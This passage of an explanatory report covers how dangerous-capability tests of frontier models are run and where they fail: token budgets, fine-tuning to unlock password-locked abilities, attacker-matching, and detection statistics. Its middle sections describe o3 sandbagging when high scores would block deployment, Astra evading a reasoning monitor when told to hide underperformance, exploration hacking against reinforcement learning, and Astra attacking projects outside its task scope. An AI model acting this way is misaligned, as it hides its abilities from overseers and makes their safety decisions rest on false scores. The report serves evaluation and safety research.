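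In these tests, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That 25-fold increase is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds roughly 5.4 points. Another 25 points at the same rate would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens per attempt. Each further gain of the same size therefore takes far more tokens than the last, but a model can cross a threshold well before the budget becomes impractically large.

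A tight token budget also lowers scores most on the hardest tests. AISI found in *More compute, more capability* that models tend to need more tokens for tasks that take a skilled person longer, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. One of AISI's tests is a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

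AISI also estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, for a model to complete it 80% of the time. For the best recent models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this estimate from about 2 hours to about 14. The 14-hour figure is partly an extrapolation, because AISI says the longest task in the set would take a person 12 hours. Two of the newest models solved nearly all the longest tasks even with 2.5 million tokens, so the test was too easy to show how much a larger budget would help them.

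Larger token budgets raise scores much more on some tests than on others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven sets of tasks, with limits of between 5 million and 100 million tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, going from the usual budget to 5 million tokens raised scores by an average of 11.9 points. The gain was similar on a small set of hard mathematics problems, but only 0.3 points on medical conversations. Scores on two sets of programming tasks also rose very little, but testers already gave models generous budgets for those.

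In cybersecurity, a larger budget may help models more with attack than with defense. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compared hacking challenges with a test in which the model investigates an attack as a defender would. Spending more raised success rates in the hacking challenges but did not meaningfully improve results in the defensive test, where models often used the extra money for further searches after they had missed the key clue. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running an exploit to see whether it succeeds.

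Testers can check whether the token budget was too small by plotting the score against the number of tokens used. If the score is still rising when the test stops, the budget was too small to show the model's limit. All ten models AISI tested on its hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. A flat curve is more reassuring, but McFadyen and colleagues warn that it may result from a time limit or poor memory handling, and that the model might score higher in a better harness.

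Such tests are still affordable for a large developer. AISI paid about $10 per attempt on average at the 50-million limit, and never more than $60. Irregular's hardest challenges cost close to $100. The expense comes from running many tasks several times each.

### Training for the task

Testers can also fine-tune the model (train it further on examples of the task), which may bring out an ability that no prompt has revealed. To find out how well fine-tuning does this, researchers need a model whose hidden ability they already know.

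In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Without the password, one model with 7 billion parameters wrote code as badly as a model with 1 billion. The researchers then fine-tuned the models without using the password and measured how much of the hidden ability came back.

Training on good examples restored most of the ability that the researchers had locked behind passwords. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, a single example was often enough. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred, perhaps because each one gives the model less to learn from. Training on one subject often unlocked others as well, even when each subject had a different password.

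Training on a mediocre model's answers worked less well. The locked model became better than its teacher but stayed below its own full ability, however many examples it saw. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the conclusions from tests like Anthropic's 2024 evaluation of Claude 3, in which Anthropic tried to bring out the model's biological and hacking abilities by training it on answers from an earlier Claude.

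If testers have no good examples but can recognize a good answer, they can use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and is rewarded for the correct ones. This recovered most of the hidden ability in coding. It worked poorly in mathematics when the model started out imitating a very weak model, because its attempts included too few correct answers to reward.

The password-locked models were small by current standards, and a password is a simple way to hide an ability. An ability that a model has never shown in training may be harder to elicit than one that researchers deliberately strengthened and then hid. Fine-tuning on human examples could become less effective as models improve, because people cannot demonstrate tasks that are beyond them. A model's best approach to a task may also differ from a person's. Redwood Research reports that on RE-Bench, a set of AI research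 tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human participants did. Training the agents to work like people might therefore make them perform worse.

Fine-tuning can also raise a score too far, because the model may learn a new skill from the examples instead of revealing one it already had. A user who can only type prompts would never get that skill. But anyone can download and alter the parameters of an open-weight model, so its users can do the training themselves, and testers should count those gains.

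### Matching the attacker

No test can cover every prompt, tool and budget, so developers need a standard for when to stop. The sensible one is for testers to match the skill, time and money of the users they stand in for. The EU's Code of Practice contains a version of this. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), developers who sign the Code must use elicitation methods that are at least state-of-the-art and that match both the capabilities of potential misusers and the way the developers expect people to use the model.

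Redwood Research gives the example of a test team with 100 full-time contractors. Such a team probably outnumbers the lone terrorists who might try to use the model, and its members are probably more skilled. If the team cannot get the model to do something dangerous, the terrorists are unlikely to succeed.

The standard requires different tests for different thresholds. A competent test team can easily outdo the novices described in OpenAI's High level for biology, but would find it much harder to match the well-funded team described in Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic may have learned very little about what such a team could achieve from testers who spent a few weeks and a few thousand dollars.

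Developers seldom state these assumptions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined a policy under which the company would match elicitation to the resources of the attackers in each scenario. The reviewers gave the policy 75% on this point and wanted to know what resources the company thought attackers had and how much compute it would use for fine-tuning.

Without such details, an outsider cannot tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a weak test. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, argues that a claim about a model's ability that omits elicitation details is only a claim about a testing configuration. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) proposes that developers publish their results as lower bounds, along with the test conditions. For a hacking test, those conditions would include at least the tools,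 the harness, the token limit and the number of attempts.

A useful report would also give results at more than one budget. McFadyen and colleagues explain that high-budget scores help indicate what well-funded attackers could do, and low-budget scores how easily people with fewer resources could misuse the model. A developer that publishes only one kind of score leaves out one of these groups.

### When better methods reach the public

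Testers can meet this standard at release and fall short of it six months later, even if the model hasn't changed. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games nearly tripled when OpenAI changed two settings in the harness. Others are also building and publishing better harnesses. In summer 2026, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) rewarded open-source solutions to the same games. The winner got a small open-source model to play by writing and running its own Python code.

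Falling prices have a similar effect. AISI notes that as the cost per token drops, more people can afford the budgets at which a model performs best. A hobbyist may later be able to afford an attack that only a well-funded group could pay for when the model was released.

A developer has some protection if it hosts the model, meaning that the model runs only on the developer's servers and users reach it over the internet. No test team can match the combined ingenuity of everyone who builds harnesses, but Redwood Research points out that testers can read about a better method, once it is published, as easily as a lone attacker can. They can then repeat the test with it, and the developer can tighten its restrictions if the model now crosses a threshold. Through its research on measuring the impact of elicitation, METR aims to roughly predict how much later improvements might add, which could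 help a developer decide how often to retest.

This works only if the developer repeats the tests, and only while nobody has stolen the model. The developer of an open-weight model cannot take back the copies people have downloaded. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* therefore calls for elicitation testing before release when the developer will have no control over the model afterwards.

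### Whether such an attacker exists

A developer could object that no real attacker could match this effort. Testers may have a helpful-only model, a custom harness, weeks of expert help and a budget of 50 million tokens. A criminal paying with a stolen credit card has none of these and must also get around safeguards. If testers push the score as high as they can, the developer may restrict a model that would have done little harm.

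Some of the research supports this objection. In half their main runs, McFadyen and colleagues told the model whether each answer was right and let it try again, up to 999 times. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. Without feedback, the model still earned credit if any of its answers was correct. When the researchers counted only its first or last answer, success rates fell on most of the tests. A novice trying to follow a biological protocol has nobody to tell him which of several answers is right, and may not find out until an experiment fails.

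The objection is much weaker for hacking. An attacker can usually see whether he has broken into a system, so a test that reports success gives the model little help it would not get in a real attack. The budgets are modest too. If 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and no more than $60, a limit of 2.5 million probably stops the model after a few dollars' worth of work. Plenty of criminals could spend more. Not everyone who misuses a model has to be an expert in elicitation, since one skilled person can publish a harness that thousands of others use. In the ARC-AGI-3 case, the improvement came from settings that OpenAI already used in its own products.

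Developers can answer much of the objection by estimating the cost to an attacker. Irregular has proposed a measure called cost per success, which AISI describes as the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If twenty attempts at $10 each produce four working exploits, each exploit costs $50. Almost anyone could afford that, whereas an exploit that costs $500,000 in tokens would be affordable mainly to governments and large criminal groups.

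The measure leaves out the skill needed to set up the attack, and it would be less informative in biology, where the hard part may happen in a laboratory. For biology, a developer could run the same test twice, once with novices using the model and once with experts. If only the experts get dangerous help, the model may still be below a threshold written for novices, at least until someone turns the experts' methods into a tool that novices can use.

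## Models that hide capability or recognise a test

Suppose a model could complete 60% of the attacks in a hacking test but completes only 20%. The testers may have given it too few tools, in which case better elicitation will raise the score. But the model may also have noticed that the company it was attacking was fictional, concluded that nothing was at stake, and given up early. Or it may have worked out that a high score would delay its release, and failed some of the attacks on purpose.

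Researchers call a model's recognition of a test "evaluation awareness" and its deliberate underperformance "sandbagging". Testers can address evaluation awareness by making the test look more like ordinary use and checking whether the model behaves differently when it mentions being tested. These methods won't help much with a model that sandbags on anything dangerous, whether or not it suspects a test. Giving the model extra tools won't help much either, because it can deliberately fail with those too. Testers have to find signs of sandbagging in the model's reasoning or behaviour, or train the model on the task until it does its best.

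A model can recognize a test and still try as hard as it can. A model can also sandbag without having plans of its own. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, point out that a malicious developer could train a model to fail dangerous-capability tests. A well-meaning developer could cause the same failure by accident, for instance by trying to erase dangerous knowledge with a shallow method that leaves it in place.

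### Evaluation awareness

The most capable models can often tell when they are being tested, according to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a tool for measuring this ability. Models can also come to mention tests more often without being trained to. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) studied OpenAI's o3 model during reinforcement learning meant to improve its abilities. On alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, the rate at which o3 remarked in its reasoning that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6% over the training studied.

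On capability tests, the same figure stayed at zero throughout. A broader habit, which Schoen and Nitishinskaya call metagaming, increased on both kinds of test. It covers any reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the work. On a capability test, thinking about the grader would normally push a model toward a higher score, unless it has a reason to score low.

These figures count only what a model writes down, and a model could stop writing about oversight while still taking it into account. In one test that gave o3 an incentive to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples late in capability training to 2.7% at release, and misbehavior fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet say whether o3 had learned to behave well for good reasons or had learned not to mention its reasons.

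Newer models more often show awareness that they are being tested, at least on alignment tests. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, examined Astra before its release. OpenAI reports that Astra showed awareness in 41.1% of Apollo's samples at extra-high reasoning effort, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At maximum effort, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to give any alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model voiced so much awareness.

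A developer can check how much test awareness affects results by excluding the affected samples. OpenAI simulated its employees' coding work with Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, and found signs of awareness in 9.6% of Astra's runs and 2.8% of Sol's. Astra also received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehavior than Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task on which either model had voiced awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags, so voiced awareness probably doesn't explain its better behavior. This check can't exclude tasks on which a model was aware of the test but didn't say so.

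Test awareness is hard to measure even when a model voices it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 4.8* that Anthropic found more voiced awareness in that model than in its recent predecessors. A second measurement indicated the opposite, but Anthropic was confident that it was wrong.

Recognizing a test often has little effect on a model's behavior. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites research in which voiced awareness had a limited effect on behavior, and other research suggesting that models are more sensitive to safety tests than to capability tests. But Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that o3's awareness affected how often it misbehaved. Awareness can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In simulated hacking challenges run by AISI, Astra sometimes attacked software projects outside the scope of its task, and in its reasoning it frequently raised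 the possibility that the setting was fake. According to OpenAI, AISI doesn't yet know how much this influenced Astra's actions.

### Sandbagging without instructions

The o3 research also tested for sandbagging. The model answered questions after learning that a high score would have an unwelcome result, such as its developer removing the ability and not deploying the model. Nobody told it to underperform, but Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that it did so in 1.7% of samples late in capability training and in 10.8% by the time of release. It seems to have underperformed at least partly because of the consequences for its deployment or abilities.

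They also ran a reversed version, in which a low score would block deployment. During training, o3 reasoned more and more about the evaluation in the original version but not in the reversed one. That suggests the incentive mattered, because the two versions differed only in which scores would block deployment.

A capability threshold creates much the same incentive, since a high score can lead the developer to restrict the model. Developers don't usually tell the model this during a real test, but they publish their rules, and a model could learn about them from its training data. Still, the o3 test was contrived, its questions weren't a real test for a dangerous capability, and the released model underperformed in only about one sample in ten.

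Anthropic looked for sandbagging in its dangerous-capability tests of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. It used a model to check a random sample of 1,000 transcripts for sandbagging or refusals. Anthropic thought a sandbagging model would probably mention what it was doing at least sometimes, though not necessarily every time. Mowshowitz objected in *Claude Opus 4.6* that this assumption would probably fail just when the danger became serious.

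### What Astra did when instructed

OpenAI's tests of Astra made that objection more pressing. OpenAI told Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to underperform on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to weapons, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A monitor then checked the models' reasoning for signs of sandbagging. When OpenAI also told the models to avoid detection, the monitor caught nearly all of Sol's sandbagged answers but fewer than 11% of Astra's. On an internal programming test, it caught none of Astra's.

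OpenAI also tried the first layer of the monitoring system it uses in practice, which checks the model's actions as well as its reasoning. That layer caught almost none of either model's sandbagging on WMDP, even when OpenAI had not asked the models to hide it. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, the company "would likely be unable to catch it reliably."

These results show what Astra can do when told to, but they are weak evidence of what it would do unprompted. When OpenAI asked it to sandbag and merely mentioned that its reasoning was monitored, Astra made no apparent attempt to hide what it was doing. AISI looked for unprompted sabotage of AI safety research and found none, although sabotaging research is different from deliberately failing a capability test. AISI also found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but did not directly test whether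 it would succeed.

A clean record of reasoning from Astra is therefore much weaker evidence against sandbagging than one from GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitor would probably have detected sandbagging by Sol. With Astra, the developer has to rely more on the model being disinclined to sandbag.

### Finding a sandbagger and restoring its performance

Taylor and colleagues, who work at AISI, Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI, tested whether investigators could find sandbagging models without being told which they were. One team prepared five models. Two sandbagged on at least one test, while the other three performed normally but had distracting habits, such as switching languages. A second team had 160 person-hours to tell them apart. It classified only one model correctly, missing a sandbagger and accusing all three harmless models.

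The investigators then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. They classified two of the five correctly, still slightly worse than the 2.5 expected from tossing a coin. Training on a single correct demonstration of the task brought every sandbagging model up to its full performance. But some of the harmless models also improved, so the investigators couldn't treat a higher score as proof of sandbagging.

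Confusing a model that hides an ability with one that misunderstands the question does little harm to a decision about release, because the developer needs to know how well the model can do. A score of 70% after training is just as worrying in either case. The developer still has good reason to find out which it was, since a model that conceals one ability may be untrustworthy in other ways.

Taylor and colleagues made both sandbaggers from the same base model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, and locked the hidden abilities with passwords. They warn that sandbagging might be harder to train out of a model that does it for reasons of its own. The experiment also had too few models, and only one team of investigators, to give a reliable detection rate.

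### The argument from training on the task

More generally, a developer can try to undo sandbagging by collecting dangerous tasks, training the model on some of them, and testing it on the rest. According to Redwood Research, the resulting score will be close to the model's real ability only if certain conditions hold. If the model would sandbag on the test tasks, it must also sandbag on the training tasks, and the training must penalize that underperformance and succeed in removing it.

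This might work because a rule like "do badly on this kind of question" is simple. A few examples may be enough to remove it, just as they are often enough to stop a model refusing requests. The single demonstration in the experiment by Taylor and colleagues fits this explanation.

The argument can fail if the developer has few dangerous tasks to train on. In an example from Redwood Research, a developer has ten, including secretly cooperating with another AI, and randomly puts five in the training set and five in the test set. If the model sandbags only on secret cooperation, there is a 50% chance that this task ends up in the test set and the model is never trained on it.

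Developers sometimes deliberately train a model on different tasks from the test tasks, so that training reveals an ability instead of teaching it, but this too can leave sandbagging in place. Taylor and colleagues found that training on tasks where a model was not sandbagging did not restore its performance on the tasks where it was. Training the models not to refuse also failed, which suggests that a helpful-only version could still sandbag. Greenblatt and colleagues had found in 2024 that training on one subject often unlocked performance on others, but their models were underperforming on all of those subjects, so the training had underperformance to correct.

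Training on a large set of tasks doesn't always remove sandbagging. If a model sandbags on 2 tasks out of 1,000, its average performance barely changes, and training may not correct the behavior. That would matter a great deal if success at one of those two tasks were enough to cross the threshold.

Training also fails to penalize sandbagging when graders can't recognize the best performance. If a model could design an excellent experiment but graders can't distinguish it from a merely good one, the model gets the same score for either. Redwood Research notes that people can partly compensate by taking more time, for instance by spending a week evaluating something an AI produced in five minutes. The problem should be smaller in hacking, where an exploit either works or doesn't, than in open-ended biological design.

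Reinforcement learning may fail even with good grading, because it can reward only what the model tries. In one common method, the model makes several attempts at each task, and training favors those that score above the group's average. If every attempt scores zero, none beats the average, and the model learns nothing about how to do the task.

A model could keep an ability hidden by avoiding its best approaches during reinforcement learning, which researchers call exploration hacking. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to underperform in this way on biosecurity and AI research tasks. Reinforcement learning then failed to restore the abilities, although the models still did well on related tasks. Greenblatt and colleagues had used reinforcement learning to recover most of the hidden coding ability in their models, but their success does not guarantee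 that the method will work against other kinds of sandbagging.

Jang and colleagues found that training on good examples quickly restored the abilities of the models they had made, and that monitoring could detect the underperformance. They also found that current frontier models sometimes reason about holding back in training if they know enough about the situation, but don't seem inclined to act on it consistently. The problem is harder when an ability is so advanced that nobody can write a good example, because the developer then has to rely on reinforcement learning, which a sandbagging model may be able to resist.

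### Whether sandbagging would show

Redwood Research also gave reasons to think that sandbagging was unlikely or would be noticeable. It doubted that the models of the time could reason reliably about when to underperform, though this is less reassuring after the results for o3 and Astra. It also argued that deliberate failure might stand out in the scores, because a new model usually does better than the last and most models do better on easy questions than on hard ones.

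If a model sandbags on only a few tasks, those scores may look odd next to the others. Sandbagging on many tasks might avoid this but would give developers more chances to train the behavior away, because they are constantly trying to make the model better at useful work.

But odd scores often have innocent causes. Astra scored 0% on the retired protein-binding test, as did a helpful-only version that OpenAI tested, although an older model had done better. Sandbagging might produce such a drop, but an outsider cannot tell from the scores whether it did. A small shortfall would be even harder to spot. A model that could score 65% may score 55%, below a 60% threshold, and still look like a steady improvement on its predecessor.

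The opposite view is that models' growing awareness of being tested undermines every test meant to rule out a capability. Li and colleagues argue that results lose validity if models behave differently in tests than in real use. This objection doesn't apply when a model succeeds at a dangerous task, since it cannot produce a working exploit by deliberately underperforming, and OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra in cybersecurity rests on exploits that worked. But OpenAI kept Astra below Critical in biology because of low scores, which are open to doubt.

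OpenAI took one precaution by also reporting scores from helpful-only models on the four current tests for Critical biology. On the SHP2 test, the helpful-only version scored 0.35, slightly below the ordinary version. On a test of predicting how well coronaviruses enter cells, the helpful-only version scored 0.45 and the ordinary one 0.42, both well below the 0.75 that would have caused concern. Refusals therefore probably don't explain the low results, though sandbagging still could.

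Awareness does not undermine every rule-out test, because recognizing a test lowers a capability score only if the model also has a reason to do badly and acts on it. Even when the incentive was explicit, o3 deliberately underperformed in a minority of samples. The low biology scores are still some evidence that Astra lacks the ability, but the strength of that evidence now depends more on how likely Astra is to underperform deliberately than on how likely OpenAI is to catch it.

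Taylor and colleagues recommend that, for now, developers train a model on the test task to remove any sandbagging. Very few examples may be enough if they are good, but the training could also teach the model something new.

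## The chance of missing a crossed threshold

Testers can miss a crossed threshold even when the model does its best in a good harness, because they have a limited number of tests and can run each one only so many times. Simple mathematics shows how easily either limit can hide a crossing.

### A formula for detection

In *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), Bova, Di Stefano and Han place every AI model on a single scale of danger, and place each test on the same scale at the level of danger it can reveal. A model always fails tests above its own level, and may pass or fail those below it. Testers estimate the model's level as that of the highest test it passes. If a model at level 7 passes tests at levels 2, 3 and 5 and fails the rest, the estimate is 5.

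The formula also depends on what Bova and colleagues call test sensitivity, r(y), which is the rate at which tests around level y reveal a model's ability, leaving aside any harder tests. If the sensitivity around level 6 is 2, the tests between levels 6.0 and 6.1 have roughly a 20% chance (2 × 0.1) of revealing the ability of a model above that range.

Suppose the sensitivity is the same at every level, and call it k. The threshold is at y*, and the model's real level, y, is somewhat higher. Only tests between y* and y can show that the model has crossed, because easier tests don't prove it and the model can't pass harder ones. The crossing goes unnoticed if all of those tests miss it. To find the chance of that, divide the distance between y* and y into many thin slices and multiply together the chances of a miss in each. The result is exp(−k(y − y*)), so:

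chance of detection = 1 − exp(−k(y − y*))

If sensitivity varies, the area under r between y* and y replaces k(y − y*).

When a model's capability y first reaches the threshold y*, the chance of detecting the crossing is zero, however good the tests are, because no test lies between the threshold and the model. The chance of detection is 1 − exp(−k(y − y*)), so it reaches 95% only when the model is about 3/k beyond the threshold. On average, the estimate of the model's capability is about 1/k below its real level.

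Nobody has measured k for a real set of tests. This illustration uses a k of 1 and a threshold at level 5.

| Model's real level | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0% |
| 5.5 | 39% |
| 6 | 63% |
| 7 | 86% |
| 8 | 95% |

A developer with these tests would underestimate its models by about one level on average. When a model reached level 6, there would still be a 37% chance that the tests put it below level 5. Doubling the tests' sensitivity would halve how far past level 5 a model had to be for a given chance of detection. That chance would reach 95% at level 6.5 instead of 8, but it would still be zero at level 5.

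The formula applies to a developer that waits for proof that a model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI's rule-out tests for biology lie below the threshold on this scale, so when a model passes them, OpenAI can restrict it before it crosses the threshold. Whether this is early enough depends on the size of the safety margin.

### What the simulations found

Bova and colleagues simulated a strong and a weak set of tests on a scale from 0 to 10, with danger rising one level per time step. The strong tests were four times as sensitive as the weak ones. Sensitivities of 2 and 0.5 reproduce the results in the first row of the table, where the threshold is level 5.

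| Scenario | Average delay, strong tests | Average delay, weak tests | Crossing missed, strong tests | Crossing missed, weak tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sensitivity at every level | 0.5 steps | 1.5 steps | almost never | just under 10% |
| Sensitivity falls to 0.1 above level 6 | just under 0.5 steps | 1.27 steps | about 10% | about 40% |
| The same fall, with the threshold above it | about 1 step | about 1 step | over 80% | over 80% |

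When sensitivity fell above level 6, the weak tests' average delay shortened from 1.5 steps to 1.27. The average includes only crossings that the tests eventually detect, so it left out the many that they would previously have detected late but now missed altogether. A developer that judges its tests by how quickly they caught past crossings could therefore mistake a decline in sensitivity for an improvement.

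Concentrating the tests at high levels can leave policymakers with little warning. When Bova and colleagues reversed the pattern, with little testing below level 6 and much more above it, the expected delay rose by about one step, and the estimate was far too low by the time a model reached the threshold. Tests that cover only the levels just above today's models do badly too, because the estimates fall further behind as models improve. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the budget between these levels and the high ones.

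Another simulation modeled what might happen if competition led companies to spend less and less on new tests. The estimates were accurate for a while because the early tests still covered the models' current level. Once models outgrew those tests, the chance of detecting a crossed threshold fell sharply. A developer whose tests have worked well so far may therefore have few that can detect the next level of danger.

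### Problems with the assumptions

Bova and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. The single scale is a simplification, since a model's ability varies greatly between kinds of work. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) reports that time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. A model can therefore be far beyond a threshold in one subject and far below it in another. Running a separate calculation for each subject would help, but it would miss dangers that come from a combination of abilities.

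The formula also assumes that a model never passes a test above its real level, which rules out false positives. In practice, models sometimes cheat or recall answers from their training. Since the estimate is the highest level at which the model passes any test, one false pass is enough to raise it. If a developer runs 50 tests that are too hard for the model, and each has a 2% chance of a false pass, there is a 64% chance that at least one makes the model look more dangerous than it is.

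A model can also pass a test without cheating and still be less useful outside it. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that benchmarks favor tidy tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong. He says internal data from OpenAI and Google show that models can handle only much shorter tasks in real research than the benchmarks imply. This is a good reason to doubt forecasts of automated research that rely on benchmarks alone, but a weaker objection to hacking tests on real software, such as those in which Astra broke into a hardened browser.

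The sensitivity of real tests is also very hard to determine. Bova and colleagues considered two published sets of evaluations, by Apollo Research and METR, and could not readily convert the results into values of r(y). They suggest calibrating each test experimentally. Researchers could, for instance, count how often a test reveals the abilities of password-locked models. However, a test that works on these models may not work on a model that hides its abilities in another way.

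Perhaps the most doubtful assumption is that failing the harder tests provides no information about whether a model will pass an easier one. Suppose each of five tests has a 30% chance of missing a crossed threshold. If the misses are independent, all five tests miss it only 0.24% of the time (0.3 to the fifth power). But if they miss it for the same reason, such as a harness that deletes the model's reasoning or a model that deliberately underperforms, all five miss it 30% of the time, and adding more tests of the same kind does little to reduce that.

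### What a run of failures rules out

Testers may also miss an ability because they didn't try often enough. If a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each attempt, it fails n independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. After n failures and no success, testers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any value of p that would make such a run of failures less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives the highest success rate they can't rule out:

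upper bound on p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The bound is 26% for 10 attempts and 3% for 100. The true rate may well be much lower, or zero, but the failures alone don't show that.

Even at a 3% success rate, a user who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, because the chance that they all fail is 0.97^100, or just under 5%. This matches the confidence level because the bound is the success rate at which testers would have had a 95% chance of seeing a success, and a user who makes as many attempts as they did has the same chance. If every test attempt fails, the result is therefore reassuring only about users who will make far fewer attempts than the testers did.

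Suppose a developer wants to be 95% confident that a user with 100 attempts has at most a 5% chance of success. The success rate per attempt must then be no higher than about 0.05%, and it takes about 5,840 failures in a row to show this. AISI paid an average of $10 per attempt for its hacking tasks, and at that price the test would cost about $58,000. A large developer could afford that for one task, but not easily for hundreds or for attacks that take many hours.

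These figures are correct only if the attempts are independent, and often they are not. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts helped only on the tasks with mixed results.

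When attempts are not independent, repeating them helps some attackers less than others. Suppose a model can always break into 3% of company networks and never into the other 97%. A criminal who attacks one particular company 100 times has only a 3% chance of success, because if the first attempt fails, the rest will too. A criminal who attacks 100 different companies has about a 95% chance of getting into at least one. The calculation above is therefore a good guide to the danger from criminals who will accept any target, but not from those who want to break into a particular company.

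Outside a test, failed attempts may also alert the people defending a network or lead the developer to close the user's account. A hundred real attempts are therefore less dangerous than a hundred laboratory attempts would suggest, unless the attacker is running a stolen or open-weight model against many separate targets.

### The network range results

AISI's tests on a simulated company network show how much uncertainty a small number of attempts leaves. The simulation, called The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack that ends with control of the whole network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

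If a model succeeds in 3 of 10 test runs, a standard 95% interval for its success rate is about 7% to 65%. At a success rate of 30%, an attacker with 10 independent attempts would succeed at least once 97% of the time. Even at 7%, the attacker would succeed at least once about half the time. A threshold that required the model to succeed in most of its attempts would therefore miss a model that an attacker willing to try repeatedly could already use.

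Earlier models had never finished the attack, but they had too few attempts to rule out a substantial success rate. AISI gave Claude Opus 4.6 ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. Ten failures leave open a success rate of up to 26%, not far below Mythos Preview's rate. Several other models had only five attempts with that budget, which leaves open a rate of up to 45%. Some of them also had ten or more attempts limited to 10 million tokens, but those are weaker evidence of whether a model could finish, since AISI found that models kept making progress when it raised the budget.

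AISI got more information from the same attempts by counting the steps each model completed. Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps and Opus 4.6 averaged 16. A score of zero out of ten would not have shown Opus's progress. Developers could use partial scores like these to see that a model is approaching a threshold, although the remaining steps may be much harder than the earlier ones.

AISI later tested a newer checkpoint (a version of the model saved later in its development), which finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The observed success rate had doubled, but if both versions had the same true success rate of 45%, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more successes about a quarter of the time.

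Other evidence makes a real improvement more likely. The newer checkpoint also finished AISI's other network simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and the earlier checkpoint had never finished it. Epoch AI, a research organization, describes the earlier checkpoint as very close to GPT-5.5 in hacking ability and the newer one as much stronger. GPT-5.5 and the earlier checkpoint each finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

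The difference between checkpoints matters for a trigger because a developer may test one version of a model and release another. Sampling noise adds to the risk of missing a crossed threshold. Suppose a model crosses the threshold if it finishes at least 5 of 10 attempts. A model with a true success rate of 60% would still fall short about 17% of the time, and the developer would release it without the added safeguards.

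Neither simulation included active defenders, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network.

### Tests that models outgrow

AISI then spent five months building a harder simulation, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted way in. AISI expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On December 1, 2026, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that both models had solved it in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had never solved it.

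Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed. By the same reasoning as for a run of failures, 12 successes out of 12 put the true success rate above 78% with 95% confidence. That is strong evidence about this network, but a perfect score can't show whether the model could break into a harder one, or how much harder. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

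A configuration mistake gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it didn't work well in the simulation, and nobody was responding to the attack, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The results are therefore a lower bound only on what the models can do from that starting position, against a network without human defenders.

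METR has had a similar problem with its time horizons. It gives a model software tasks of many lengths, fits a curve to the model's success rate, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. This works well if the model succeeds at most short tasks and fails at most long ones. If it succeeds at nearly all the long ones too, the data don't show where the curve should fall, and the time horizon becomes a guess about untested tasks.

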